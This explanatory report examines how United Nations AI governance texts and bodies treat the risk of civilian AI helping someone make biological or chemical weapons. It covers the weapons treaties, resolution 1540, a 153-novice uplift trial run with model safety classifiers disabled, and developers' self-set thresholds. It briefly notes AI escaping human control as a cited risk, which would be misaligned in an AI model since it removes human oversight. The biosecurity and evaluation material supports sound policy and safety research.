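# Weapons of mass destruction in United Nations AI governance: the Advisory Body, the Pact for the Future and the Scientific Panel

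## How the UN handles weapons of mass destruction, and what AI changes

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The United Nations deals with them through treaties, a Security Council resolution and a few offices, nearly all of them older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2023 the UN has also created separate texts and bodies for AI. These are an expert report called *Governing AI for Humanity*, a political agreement among governments called the Pact for the Future, an annex to that agreement on digital technology (the Global Digital Compact), a scientific panel, and a regular meeting of governments that receives the panel's findings. This report covers the possibility that someone could use a civilian AI system to help make a biological or chemical weapon, and which UN body, if any, is responsible for dealing with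 it.

### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The UN's definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948. Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, recounts that the Commission for Conventional Armaments wanted to set the limits of its remit, so it had to specify which weapons fell outside it. It listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect.

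That last item left the definition open, and States argued in the 1970s about how to deal with new types of WMD. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty banning them while they were still at the research stage. Western States objected to banning weapons that nobody could yet specify, and preferred a separate agreement, with a definite scope and proper verification, for each new weapon as it appeared. A 1978 General Assembly text was a compromise that put the matter under "continuing review". No general treaty followed, and there was no treaty on radiological weapons either, although Zaleski describes a joint Soviet and American proposal for one in 1979 and a decade of talks afterwards.

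AI matters here because it could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, although an AI system is not itself such a weapon under this definition.

### Three treaties and a resolution

Chemical and nuclear weapons have international inspectors. Biological weapons do not.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force on 26 March 1975 and bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only their use. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament work, puts the membership at 189 States in its *Biological Weapons Convention*. None of the treaty's 15 articles creates an organisation to carry it out. Its Implementation Support Unit sits in UNODA's Geneva branch but is funded entirely by the States parties. A review conference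 in 2022 decided to enlarge the unit from three staff members to four, according to the unit's background document on the Convention (2023).

Instead of undergoing inspections, BWC States exchange annual reports on their laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. These "confidence-building measures" are the treaty's sole reporting mechanism, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024) told a Security Council committee, and many States do not submit them. Reports are due by 15 April each year, but by November 2023, ten of the 18 States parties in the Middle East had submitted that year's report. A State that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask the Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request.

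The UN has one other tool for biological weapons. After an alleged attack with chemical or biological weapons, the Secretary-General can send a team to investigate, drawn from a roster that UNODA maintains. In July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). Governments nominate these people and UNODA trains them in small groups; 16 experts took the basic course in Johannesburg that month. The teams investigate whether a weapon was used, but they do not routinely inspect laboratories for weapons under development.

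The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has much more institutional support. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an independent body in The Hague, implements it, and the OPCW's Technical Secretariat runs verification, including inspections. The OPCW describes the regime as intrusive and notes that it covers private chemical enterprises as well as government facilities. Each State party must name a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. In a country with little chemical industry, this authority can be one or two people in a ministry.

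For nuclear weapons, the main instrument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* gives its membership as 191 States. The treaty commits the five nuclear-weapon States, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, to the goal of disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is not a party to the treaty, carries out inspections. Each non-nuclear-weapon State must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency, and the IAEA reports that by May 2023, 182 of them had brought one into force and four had not. UNODA staffs the review conferences that the parties hold about every five years. The conference of May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*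 (Goodman, 2026) points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each failed over a single regional issue.

The three treaties bind only the States that join them, but UN Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) binds every State because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. The resolution concerns non-State actors, defined as individuals or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Governments must not support non-State actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against making or acquiring these weapons, and control related materials through security measures, border checks and export licensing. The resolution does not change the three treaties, the IAEA or the OPCW.

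A Security Council committee follows up on resolution 1540. It has no inspectors either, and works from reports that governments send in. The Council set it up for no more than two years but has renewed it several times, and its present mandate runs to 30 November 2032, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. UNODA supports the committee, helps governments write their national plans and runs an online course on the resolution, largely with voluntary contributions.

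### A ban by purpose

Under the BWC and the CWC, whether something counts as a weapon depends on its intended purpose. The drafters chose this rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, because most of what goes into a biological or chemical weapon also has peaceful uses in medicine, farming or industry, and because any list of forbidden substances would go out of date as soon as a chemist made a new one.

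The CWC's version is in Article II. In the treaty text published by the OPCW, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and the chemicals used to make them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the stated purpose, so a factory with a plausible use for ten tonnes of a chemical would have to explain why it holds a thousand. The treaty's lists of chemicals, known as schedules, help organise verification but do not limit the ban. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended for a weapon is a chemical weapon even if no schedule lists it. Article I of the BWC follows the same logic, covering biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Toxins, which are poisons produced by living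 things, fall under both treaties.

If somebody used AI software to design a harmful agent that had never existed before, States would not need to amend either treaty to ban it, because it would be illegal from the moment anyone made it as a weapon. The treaties are weaker on detection. No entry in the CWC's schedules would direct inspectors towards a new chemical, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

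The treaties are harder to apply to the software itself. A chatbot is not a toxic chemical, a munition or a piece of equipment specifically designed for use with one, so it does not meet the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon. The BWC forbids States to "in any way assist, encourage or induce" anyone to make biological weapons, and a government that deliberately supplied an AI system for that purpose would breach it. But if a company offers a general product to the public and one customer in many millions abuses it, the company's legal duties depend on the law of its own country.

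The treaties reach private people only through governments. Article VII of the CWC requires each State to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to States, and to back this ban with criminal law. Article IV of the BWC calls on each State to take any national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons within its territory or control. Resolution 1540 extends the duty to States outside the treaties and requires laws that also cover anyone who assists or finances an attempt. The OPCW lists terrorist groups, other criminals and lone individuals among those who could bring chemical weapons back, and mentions small-scale production in domestic settings.

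It is less clear how far resolution 1540's controls apply to AI models. Its "related materials" include technology as well as equipment, but only technology that a relevant treaty or arrangement covers or that a State has put on its own control list. A government could therefore bring an AI model with dangerous biological abilities under the resolution by listing it, but the text doesn't require it to. The resolution also calls on States to work with industry and tell companies about their obligations, which could apply to AI developers as readily as to chemical firms.

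### Two kinds of AI tool, and the idea of uplift

Two kinds of AI system come up in discussions of misuse, which means deliberately using a civilian system to help make or use a weapon. The first is general chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs) trained on enormous amounts of text. They can explain a technical subject, plan work and suggest why an experiment failed, and the worry is mainly that they could help people who lack training. The second is specialised design tools, which learn from scientific data such as protein structures or chemical properties and propose new molecules with properties the user asks for. These tools have mostly helped people who already know a good deal, and the worry is that a skilled person might use them to make something worse than anything found in nature.

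The division is becoming less neat. *AIxBio Horizon Scan: Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, observes that AI agents able to write code are lowering the barriers to computational biology, so a novice may be able to get a chatbot to run the specialist's tool. NTI also ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, in which senior leaders worked through a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with AI and that killed 60 million people. The report on it, O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, concludes that AI tools for biology are both lowering the barriers to biological weapons and increasing the maximum harm they could cause, and that existing security regimes are not equipped for this. Such an exercise records what informed people find plausible when given a scenario, but it cannot measure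 how likely the scenario is.

Uplift is an attempt to measure how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful. In its simplest form, it is the success rate of people with AI divided by the success rate of similar people without it. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the chance of success. People without AI still have search engines, textbooks and videos, so a chatbot that recites a textbook may look alarming but provide very little uplift. A large ratio can still leave a small absolute risk if almost nobody succeeds without AI, though the risk also depends on how many people try.

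### The trial with 153 novices

Leading AI models have outscored human experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. Until 2026, only a few public hands-on studies had tested whether this ability helps untrained people do laboratory work, and most were very short or had ten participants or fewer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that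 normally screen for dangerous requests switched off. Participants received no protocol or coaching, and had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The team chose its main measure in advance, and the people who judged success did not know which group a participant belonged to.

That main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. Chance could easily explain the difference. With only nine successes in all, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

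The more detailed results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated an uplift of about 1.4 on a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped. When they broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

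Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Judging by the chat logs, one reason is that the models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often gave wrong answers when a task required precise genetic detail.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into virologists, but rather weak evidence about the models of December 2026. It gave the novices a fully equipped laboratory and stopped well short of making a weapon, so a real attacker would have faced a harder task, including finding the equipment and avoiding notice. However, developers have since replaced the models several times, with the greatest gains in the kind of long, technical work where the novices got stuck. The trial also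 did not test trained biologists or specialised design tools.

### How developers rate their own models

AI companies have not waited for trials of this size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The companies make these decisions under safety frameworks that they write themselves. A typical framework commits the company to stronger protections once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a threshold.

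Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

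These ratings can seem inconsistent with the trial, partly because Hong and colleagues asked whether they could detect an effect, whereas a cautious developer asks whether it can rule one out. With an interval as wide as theirs, neither may be possible. The models are also more than a year apart. But the company that sells the model also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and announces the result, and neither the weapons treaties nor resolution 1540 requires any international body to check.

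### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Secretary-General sets up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 experts. |
| September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Days later the General Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future as resolution 79/1, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and limits both to the non-military domain. |
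| February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members. |
| May 2026 | The NPT Review Conference ends in deadlock. |
| July 2026 | Governments meet in Geneva for the Dialogue and take up the Panel's first report. |
| December 2026 | The BWC's 2023–2026 programme of meetings reaches its last month. The next review conference is due no later than 2027. |

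## What "Governing AI for Humanity" says about biological and chemical misuse

On 26 October 2023, the UN Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, for twelve months to recommend how the world should govern AI. He had suggested such a body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society but served as individuals, so their statements do not commit those institutions.

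The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published two reports titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, dates the final report's launch to 19 September. The members describe each report as a majority consensus, meaning that they broadly agreed with the text but did not have to endorse every point. According to the UN, they wrote the interim report in under two months and the final one in under three. If a sentence is missing from either report, the cause could be an objection from some members, a layout decision, or haste.

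The final report has seven recommendations:

1. a scientific panel to publish a yearly report on what AI can do and what its risks are;
2. a policy dialogue among governments and others, twice a year;
3. an exchange for technical standards;
4. a network of training centres;
5. a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and models;
6. a framework for the data that developers use to train AI;
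7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

None of the recommendations in "Governing AI for Humanity" mentions weapons, but two could cover them. The proposed panel would issue extra reports when new risks emerged, and at the proposed dialogue governments could volunteer information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. Such incidents could include a biological attack planned with a chatbot, but also a stock-market crash. The General Assembly created its own versions of the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

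### The warning of December 2023

The plainest statement on the subject in either report is a sentence in the interim one: "AI models could lower the barriers for access to weapons of mass destruction." The Advisory Body gave no source and did not distinguish biological weapons from chemical or nuclear ones. But the sentence is about access for people who could not otherwise get such weapons, which is the core of the misuse problem.

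"Governing AI for Humanity" cites biological and chemical misuse as one reason the world needs an international function for monitoring AI risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergencies. It also cites AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and AI that escapes human control. The Advisory Body's members concluded that this capacity must be created at the global level, and they estimated that the emergency-response part would take more than 36 months to set up.

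In the interim report, the members also noted that international organisations have decades of experience with dual-use technologies (those with both peaceful and hostile uses), "from chemical and biological weapons to nuclear energy", and could apply that experience to AI. They added that scientific uncertainty about a risk was no excuse for doing nothing, a principle they borrowed from environmental policy.

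The final report has no sentence about AI and access to weapons of mass destruction. The Advisory Body did not explain why, but the interim report's warning probably disappeared along with the proposal it had supported. In the interim report, each proposed function of an international regime had its own explanatory text, and the warning was part of the text on monitoring and emergencies. The final report reduces these functions to a diagram. Below it, the members pass on feedback that monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that the case for such functions had not yet been made. The final report does keep a nearby comparison with how the IAEA and the World Health Organization share information about nuclear safety and disease outbreaks, but now uses it to illustrate what the policy dialogue might do one day.

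In 2024 the members reaffirmed their earlier findings on "risks and challenges", which is the title of a chapter in the interim report. That chapter contains the passage about experience with chemical and biological weapons, so the reaffirmation covers it. The warning appears later, among the preliminary recommendations, so the reaffirmation does not show that the warning still stands.

| Subject | Interim report (December 2023) | Final report (September 2024) |
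|---|---|---|
| Access to weapons of mass destruction | One sentence: AI models could lower the barriers | No equivalent |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards in the list of risks | AI's interaction with "defence" against them | AI's interaction with "systems" |
| Lessons from biological and chemical weapons | Existing experience could help with AI risks | History of the weapons treaties, as background to a possible AI agency |
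| Global monitoring and emergency response | Among the minimum functions of an international regime | Left for a possible later agency |
| Autonomous weapons | A red line against machines targeting people on their own | Clear red lines, and a call to finish a treaty by 2026 |

### One entry in the list of risks

Both reports sort AI risks by who or what could suffer from them. The Advisory Body's members thought it "a fool's errand" to attempt a complete list of AI risks for all time, since the technology and its uses change too quickly, so they proposed to start from vulnerability. The final report groups the possible victims into individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Asking who is at risk, where, and who should answer for the harm may lead to a policy, whereas a heading such as "risk to safety" gives a government little to act on. The members used children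 as an example, with a full page on privacy, product design and research needs.

The list has one entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards, which reads in full, "interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems". It comes under individuals, in a line on physical and mental integrity, health, safety and security, alongside examples such as loneliness, autonomous cars and medical diagnosis.

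The meaning of this entry isn't obvious. The interim report had "defence" where the final one has "systems", which suggests that the members first had in mind AI working with detectors, protective equipment or emergency services. "Systems" is broader and could include weapons, reactors or laboratories. Either wording most naturally describes an AI that malfunctions or gives bad advice after somebody connects it to dangerous equipment. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with making a weapon has no such system for the AI to interact with, so the entry, read strictly, does not cover misuse. The closest match is in another group, politics and society, where terrorism and "conflict proliferation" are examples of risks to international and national security.

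The method explains the entry's odd position, though it is less clear whether it explains why the subject gets so little space. A biological weapon could harm almost anyone, so a scheme that classifies risks by their victims has no obvious place for it, and "individuals" is as suitable a category as any other.

But the method cannot explain why the report says so little about biological and chemical misuse. Lethal autonomous weapons are an example in the same line of the list, and the members made detailed recommendations about them. The interim report used the same method and still included the warning about access. Biological attack also suits an analysis based on vulnerability, because an outbreak does most damage where hospitals, laboratories and vaccine supplies are weakest, and the Advisory Body was especially concerned with poorer countries. The members could have written a good deal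 about who would be at risk from a disease made with AI's help, and where.

### A page on security, mostly about autonomous weapons

The final report has one page on AI and security. There, the Advisory Body observed that many AI technologies are more than dual-use because they are "re-purposable" by nature. The description fits a chatbot that can both tutor a chemistry student and help a poisoner, but the members did not apply it to such uses.

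Most of the page concerns armed forces and police. It lists the dangers of military AI, including arms races, a lower threshold for conflict and spread to non-State actors, then discusses autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The members reported that 120 countries supported a new treaty on these weapons, and they urged governments to finish negotiating it by 2026. They also asked for legal reviews of new weapons and common methods of testing them.

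Near the end, "Governing AI for Humanity" says that States should set up controls over the whole life of "powerful and potentially autonomous AI systems" to stop criminal or terrorist groups from acquiring them. The only control it spells out is the proper decommissioning of military AI applications, which suggests that the Advisory Body's members were thinking of something like a stolen weapon or a discarded targeting program. Someone who misuses civilian AI doesn't need to steal anything, because the product is on sale to the public. One could read "powerful" systems to include the leading commercial models, but the passage doesn't describe what controls on those would look like.

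The last sentence on the page says that "industry and other actors" should consider mechanisms to prevent misuse of AI for "malicious or unintended military purposes". This is the closest the final report comes to asking AI developers to stop customers from making weapons, but it only asks them to consider such mechanisms and doesn't name any kind of weapon.

### What 348 experts rated

The Advisory Body commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, to find out which risks worried specialists. The UN's summary of *Governing AI for humanity* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive global horizon-scanning exercise on AI risks up to that time. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries replied.

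Respondents to the Advisory Body's survey rated their concern, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that harm in each of 14 sample areas would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months. Of the respondents, 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information (for example, through disinformation), 75% about use of AI by States in armed conflict, 74% about inequality arising from control over AI, and 72% about malicious use by non-State actors. A majority were concerned or very concerned about every area except two, both of which involved unintended harm caused by AI systems.

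Biological and chemical weapons were not among the 14 areas. The item on non-State actors gave "crime, terrorism" as its examples, and the item on armed conflict gave autonomous weapons. The 72% cannot be broken down by type of misuse, because an expert who feared voice-cloning fraud would have rated the same item as one who feared an engineered virus. The results show only that concern about malicious use in general was high and evenly spread. The average rating was 4.00 among respondents from the UN's Western group of countries and 4.05 among the rest, and men and women differed by the same amount.

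According to a footnote, the members based the 14 areas on their list of risks by vulnerability. CBRN hazards were a few words in one line of that list and did not become a survey item. The survey therefore produced no percentage for them, so they are also missing from the pages that describe what experts worry about.

The wording of the question would have made the survey a poor measure of this risk anyway, because it asked about change by November 2025. A respondent could reasonably think a biological attack unlikely within 18 months and still rank it among the worst things AI might contribute to. Recruitment also matters, because the organisers invited people from their own networks and the Advisory Body's, then added people whom early respondents recommended. The published profile records whether respondents had technical, scientific, political or legal expertise, but has no category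 for biosecurity or arms control. Respondents could also write comments, but the report presents one set of these as a chart of the groups most at risk, such as children, women and the global South, which leaves no place for a type of weapon.

### How the Advisory Body classed the weapons treaties

The final report lists the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention in a one-page chart of UN documents that bear on AI governance. The chart groups the documents by subject and by the UN office concerned. Colours show whether a document "applies to AI" or "may apply to AI", and an asterisk marks those that are legally binding. Under peace and security, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs has three entries: these two treaties and a provision of the Geneva Conventions' first protocol that requires States to review the legality of new weapons.

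The Advisory Body counted 27 documents in the chart that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 that are specifically about AI, none of them binding. The BWC has an asterisk, so it must be one of the documents that only "may apply". The CWC must be too, since governments negotiated it decades ago and it is not about AI.

However, the CWC has no asterisk, which is an error because it is a binding treaty with its own inspectors. The total repeats the mistake, since exactly 23 entries have an asterisk and the CWC is not one of them. This looks like a slip in compiling the chart, which also omits the asterisk for the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, another binding treaty. Elsewhere in the report, a long footnote lists the NPT, the CWC and the BWC together as disarmament instruments that prohibit weapons of mass destruction, and puts non-binding commitments in a separate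 group at the end. The chart is not a legal opinion on chemical weapons, but a reader who relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that the CWC is non-binding.

The chart's source is the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). According to the Board's page on the white paper, a working group of UN agencies prepared it under the leadership of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The Board also surveyed 57 UN entities in February 2024 about their work on AI governance. The list of those that replied includes UNODA and the IAEA but not the OPCW.

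The members wrote that the binding documents "will require interpretation as they pertain to AI". Interpreting the BWC and the CWC would involve deciding, for instance, what a government's duty to prevent biological weapons requires when a company on its territory sells a model with advanced biological skills. The final report does not try to answer this question or propose who should work on it.

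The footnote that groups the three treaties supports the claim that the UN's existing norms can give the proposed policy dialogue a strong foundation. The Advisory Body thus included the bans on weapons of mass destruction, together with human rights and environmental law, in the basis on which governments would discuss AI.

### UNODA and the proposed AI office

UNODA has a small role in the final report. In a footnote that appears in both the summary and the main text, the Advisory Body suggested topics on which UN agencies could contribute to the policy dialogue: ethics for UNESCO, accountability for the human rights office, and "regulating AI in military systems" for UNODA. Two other footnotes mention UNODA's fellowship for young diplomats as an example of UN training. The report gives UNODA no role in dealing with civilian AI that someone turns to hostile use.

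The proposed AI office would not obviously fill the gap. The members wanted a small office in the Secretariat to report to the Secretary-General, support the panel and the dialogue, and coordinate the UN's many agencies. They wrote in the executive summary that "the focus should be on civilian applications of AI," but the longer chapter on the office does not repeat this. Some staff would be on loan from bodies such as the ITU, UNESCO, the human rights office, the UN's trade and development bodies and the UN University. A steering committee would include the ITU, UNESCO and the trade body. Neither list includes UNODA, though both are open-ended.

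An office for civilian AI could still address misuse for weapons, since the chatbots and design tools at issue are civilian products. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2025), took this approach in a report on civilian AI and international security, where it included weapons development among the ways people can misuse civilian systems. In its 2025 yearbook, SIPRI also warned that some models could help malicious actors obtain critical knowledge for making and using prohibited weapons. Under the Advisory Body's division of labour, however, UNODA had the weapons expertise and a military brief, while the AI office had the civilian brief and no named source of weapons expertise.

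Because the office would be so small, its knowledge would depend largely on borrowed staff. Its small size was partly a political concession. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reported on a confidential paper in which the United States questioned the need for new UN institutions on AI and preferred to strengthen existing efforts. The Advisory Body noted that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

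One of the office's suggested first tasks was still relevant to biological and chemical misuse. The members proposed that the dialogue begin with "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions". Help with biological and chemical weapons is among the main dangers for which AI companies set thresholds, so any serious comparison of their frameworks would soon have covered it.

### AI in science, and models that anyone can download

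An early page of the final report describes what AI can do for science, with biology as the leading example. The Advisory Body cited the prediction of more than 200 million protein structures, in a free database that over 2 million scientists use, and the later extension of this work to DNA and other molecules. It also mentioned faster discovery of chemical compounds and large-scale experiments with robots. Biosecurity experts worry that skilled attackers could misuse these specialised tools. The page includes a caution about hype and a passing condition that researchers act responsibly, but it does not mention that the same abilities could help someone make weapons.

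"Governing AI for Humanity" also discusses open and closed models. Models range from fully closed ones, which stay inside the company that built them, to fully open ones, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This matters for misuse because a company can monitor and cut off customers who use a model on its servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and those people may be able to remove its safeguards.

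The members did not make this argument. They observed that companies "often cite 'AI safety'" as a reason for secrecy, and they gave more attention to the benefits of openness, such as innovation and outside scrutiny. They also wrote that most open-source models are available through programming interfaces, with unshared code and fixed weights (the numbers a model learns in training). That describes models hosted on somebody else's servers and leaves out downloadable models, which matter most for misuse. A diagram on the same page is more informative. It reproduces a published scale of model releases on which control over risk is high for closed systems and low for open ones.

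The Advisory Body's members asked the future scientific panel to coordinate work on a graduated approach to openness. They also suggested that workshops linked to the dialogue could discuss the limits "(if any)" of open-source approaches to the most advanced AI. The final report does not suggest biological misuse as a test case for either, though it would be an obvious one.

### Possible reasons for the silence

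The Advisory Body consulted more than 2,000 experts and other interested people over five months, according to the United Nations. The annexes list its expert sessions, which the members called "deep dives". Three were on peace and security, more than on any other subject, and others dealt with health and with open-source technology. None has biosecurity or chemical weapons in its title, and no entry in the separate list of outside meetings mentions UNODA, the OPCW or the BWC. The annexes give only titles, places and dates, so these subjects may well have come up in the closed discussions, but the report's text contains little about them.

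The members may have wanted to leave weapons to the bodies already responsible for them. Their terms of reference required them to avoid duplicating forums already considering AI and to respect existing UN structures. But they addressed autonomous weapons, even though their interim report noted that governments were already discussing these under a treaty on conventional weapons. If the rule against duplication applied to biological weapons, it should have applied to autonomous weapons too.

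Lack of evidence is a better explanation. The Advisory Body aimed to concentrate on near-term risks and to ground its work in science, and in 2024 there was little public laboratory evidence on whether AI helped untrained people at all, so a cautious author might have said nothing. But months earlier the members had argued that uncertainty should not lead to paralysis, and their final report mentions "superintelligence", which they said today's systems did not show. One sentence saying that the risk was serious, disputed and in need of study would have been consistent with the evidence, and the scientific panel they were proposing was well suited to study it.

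*Governing AI for Humanity* did at least point the scientific panel to existing work on biological and chemical misuse. It advised the panel to build on the UK-commissioned scientific report on advanced AI, which has since become the International AI Safety Report. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the latest edition still finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk from biological and chemical weapons.

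## Weapons treaties as models for an international AI agency

The longest discussion of weapons treaties in the Advisory Body's final report comes near the end. The members' terms of reference required them to consider the functions, form and timing of a new international agency for AI, and they did so by looking at how governments had handled earlier dangerous technologies. They asked what the designers of such an agency could learn from the history of the biological and chemical weapons treaties, but did not discuss whether AI might help someone break those treaties.

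The Advisory Body did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being. But it thought that if AI's risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", States might have to consider an institution with powers to monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules.

### From the Hague Conventions to chemical inspectors

The oldest precedent in the discussion is the control of chemical weapons, from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Advisory Body described this history as a long record of restricting access to chemicals with both peaceful and hostile uses, regulating their storage and handling, and forbidding anyone to turn them into weapons.

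The Hague and Geneva agreements restricted the use of chemical weapons in war, but States could still make and stockpile them. International inspection of chemical plants began only with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force 98 years after the first Hague conference. If AI followed the same path, governments would ban certain uses early on, but international inspections would not begin for several generations.

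Among the weapons bodies, the OPCW is still the closest match for AI in its oversight of private industry. Private companies hold most of the world's industrial chemicals, as they hold most advanced AI models, and the OPCW inspects private plants even though nearly all of these companies have peaceful purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce rules through AI chips, cites another parallel. The OPCW monitors precursors, the chemicals that could be made into weapons, and an AI agency could monitor computing power in a similar way.

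This would work better for the training of models than for their misuse. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are hard to conceal. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs only an account with its provider, or a downloaded copy and enough hardware to run it. People can also copy a downloaded model as often as they like, whereas a chemical plant uses up its precursors.

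### Limits on gene-splicing, and scientific advice

For biology, the Advisory Body looked beyond the ban on weapons to the limits on recombinant DNA research, or gene-splicing, that date from 1975. These limits tied a laboratory's level of containment to the estimated risk of the experiment, and effectively prohibited any experiment if nobody could guarantee containment. The Advisory Body also mentioned the continuing restrictions on human cloning as an example of the kind of "red line" that AI research might one day need.

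AI companies already apply a version of the first idea in their safety frameworks. But containment mainly guards against accidents. A sealed laboratory stops an organism from escaping but does little to stop a scientist who means to take it out. The 1975 limits also began with scientists, at a conference in California, and public funding bodies could later back them by refusing grants, but they can't put that pressure on a company that pays for its own AI research.

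The members noted that some of these regimes include continuing scientific assessment, and gave the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and article XII of the BWC as examples. The board is a standing group of experts who advise the head of the OPCW. Article XII only provides for a conference of governments to review how the treaty is working, taking new science into account. An AI agency modelled on article XII would therefore have a diplomatic meeting every few years instead of its own standing group of scientists like the OPCW's.

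### The bargain behind the IAEA

The members gave nuclear energy the most space. The IAEA rests on what they called a grand bargain, in which countries share the benefits of nuclear energy in power generation, farming and medicine, and in exchange guarantee that they will not use it for weapons. The agency acquired its powers in stages. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that a UN conference approved the agency's statute in 1956 and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded its mandate in 1968. An AI agency could likewise start with modest tasks and gain inspectors later.

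The Advisory Body itself explained where the comparison with nuclear energy fails. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, which are unevenly distributed and largely controlled by governments. AI has a very wide range of uses, and companies as well as States control its most powerful forms. The IAEA's bargain also concerned weapons that are "expensive to build and difficult to hide", whereas the members expected weaponizing AI to be neither.

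This last objection only partly applies to biological and chemical misuse. Asking a chatbot for advice is cheap and easy to hide, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment, a workspace and practical skill, and the purchases and premises may leave traces. An inspector of AI companies would be poorly placed to notice these traces, and that job belongs to police, customs officers and suppliers.

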